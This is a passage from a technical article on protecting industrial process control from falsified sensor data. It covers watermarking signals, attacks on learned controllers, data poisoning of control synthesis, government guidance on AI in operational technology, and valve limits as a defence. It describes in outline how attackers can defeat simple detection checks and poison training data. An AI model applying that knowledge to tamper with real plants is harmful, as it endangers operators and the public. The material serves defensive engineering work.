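where J₀ is the error without the signal. Doubling the signal cuts the detection time to a quarter and quadruples the extra squared error. A plant pays this price every day, even if nobody ever attacks it. It also gets a benefit that has nothing to do with attacks, because random valve moves help engineers separate the valve's effect from that of the feed water when they fit a model to the archive.

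Like a step test of the valve, the check also detects a stuck thermometer but not a constant bias. A more capable attacker can defeat simple versions of the check. *Detecting Integrity Attacks on Control Systems* notes that earlier designs assumed the attacker does not use live data to construct plausible readings, and proposes a signal and detector for an attacker who does. *Dynamic Watermarking* (2016) extends the idea to plants with many sensors and actuators. The actuators add the signals, and they stop closed-loop control that relies on sensors found to be giving false readings. The plant then needs another way to run, such as holding the valve at a fixed position.

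### Attacks on learned controllers

Few published experiments falsify the measurements of a learned process controller and compare it with a conventional one. The closest recent study is *Model-Free Reinforcement Learning Control for Resilient Cyber-Physical Systems* (Garcés, Rojas and colleagues, 2026), which tested controllers on a nonlinear system with one input and one output, under false data injection and under denial of service, which blocks data. The learned part adjusted either the tuning constants of a PID controller (a PI controller with an extra term for the rate of change) or the weights in an MPC program, rather than setting the output directly. The benchmarks were ordinary PID control, MPC and adaptive control.

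Garcés and colleagues compared four reward functions. The most resilient was positive only when a combined measure of present and accumulated error fell. Two simpler rewards trained faster but were less robust. Learned tuning of MPC gave strong steady-state resilience but took longer to train than learned tuning of PID. The main conclusions compare learned controllers only with one another, so they don't show whether learning made control more or less vulnerable.

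One of their measures of resilience also needs care. It is calculated as

1 − (squared error after recovery) / (squared error before the attack)

and limited to values between 0 and 1. A controller that returns exactly to its earlier accuracy scores 0, the same as one that never recovers. Only a controller that tracks better after the attack than before it scores above 0, although the paper describes intermediate scores as partial recovery. If the errors come from the falsified reading, a controller that hides a bias could also score well while the true value is wrong.

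In a 2020 dissertation at the U.S. Air Force Institute of Technology, *Deep Learning-Based, Passive Fault Tolerant Control*, Wardell trained recurrent networks on a catalog of effects that faults and attacks can have on sensors and actuators. On a simulated four-tank system, the networks kept or regained control better than a conventional controller that first detects a fault and then reconfigures itself. The difference was largest under attacks modeled on Stuxnet. The networks could act without waiting for a detector. But Wardell used the same catalog for training and testing, so the result is weaker evidence about attacks outside it.

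Engineers can also train a policy on errors chosen to do the most damage, which is called adversarial training. *Utilizing Adversarial Training for Robust Voltage Control* (Chung and Zhang, 2026) applies this to a simulated electricity distribution network and reports that the policy kept the voltage stable under attack. In a process plant, such a policy would probably also respond less to real disturbances, as policies trained with random bias do.

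The response to a detected attack also matters. *Active Bayesian Inference for Robust Control under Sensor False Data Injection Attacks* (2026) compares several responses on a simulated cart with three sensors. One baseline ignores every sensor after an alarm and relies on a model's predictions, so it discards correct readings too. The proposed method allows for a detector that misses 30% of attacks.

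Conventional control has comparable defenses. Xiao, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Stochastic Tube-based Model Predictive Control for Cyber-Physical Systems*, combine MPC with a threshold detector and a buffer of previously planned control moves for use during an attack. They prove that the system stays stable even if the false values are arbitrarily large. The buffer has to outlast the attack, and the calculation of its length assumes that attacks occur with a limited probability, which would not hold if an attacker could interfere at every step.

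An attacker can also reach a learned controller through its training data. In simulations reported in *Data Poisoning Attacks Can Systematically Destabilize Data-Driven Control Synthesis* (2026), falsified data led a design program to confirm that its controller was stable, while the actual loop diverged. The experiment is small and does not involve a process plant, but a data historian that feeds a learned controller needs protection for the same reason a live sensor does.

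### Guidance from government agencies

*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) gives voluntary advice on securely integrating AI into operational technology, the computers and devices that monitor or control physical equipment. The U.S. Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published it jointly with eight other agencies from the United States and six other countries.

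The agencies urge caution with AI that directly influences control, because problems can escalate before operators notice them. Where AI actively updates control logic, they recommend safety thresholds, the output of alternative sensors, or other points where a person can step in. They also advise plants to train staff to check AI results against other evidence, such as separate temperature or vibration sensors and their own senses, as in Langner's point about the sound of the rotors.

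CISA also recommends logging the inputs and outputs of AI components, and including adversarial inputs and data poisoning in threat models. Input logs help investigators find out later whether a reading was false, if they have something to compare it with. CISA prefers designs that push data out of the control network without giving the AI permanent access to it. This suits a model that makes recommendations, but it fits learned controllers less well, because a controller that sends set points every minute needs a path back into the network.

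Another recommendation is a failsafe that returns the process to traditional automation or manual control. This protects against a bad policy but not necessarily against a bad reading. A PI loop using the same biased thermometer would run the heated tank even further off target than the straight-line policy does. The fallback should use a different measurement or hold the valve in place.

### Protection against faults, attacks or both

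Some protections work against both faults and attacks because they do not depend on the suspect reading. The table compares the main ones.

| Measure | Against natural faults | Against attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Independent second measurement | Yes, if the instruments share no cause of error | Yes, if the attacker cannot reach both |
| Hard limits on the valve | Yes | Yes, if the attacker cannot change the limits |
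| Separate safety system with its own transmitters | Yes | Yes, if it is isolated from the control network |
| Added random signal | Detects stuck readings, but not bias | Detects simple replay, but not a constant false bias |
| Status labels | Only for failures that the system detects | No, because an attacker may falsify the label too |
| Cleaning and calibration | Yes | Only if technicians compare their reference with the value that the controller receives |
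| Digital signatures on messages | No, because a biased thermometer sends a genuine wrong value | Yes for changes on the network, but not for tampering at the instrument |

Hard limits on the valve are easy to add and test. If the heated tank's valve can move only between 40% and 60%, the tank stays between 68 and 92 °C with feed water at 20 °C, whatever the thermometer reads. The same limits let the controller hold 80 °C for any feed temperature from 8 to 32 °C. Limits of 45% and 55% would keep the tank between 74 and 86 °C, but the controller could then hold 80 °C only with feed water between 14 and 26 °C. Limits on the set point give weaker protection, because the loop that follows the set point still relies on the thermometer.

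The limits should sit in the DCS or the valve's own controller, outside the program that runs the policy. Otherwise an attacker who gains control of that program could remove them.
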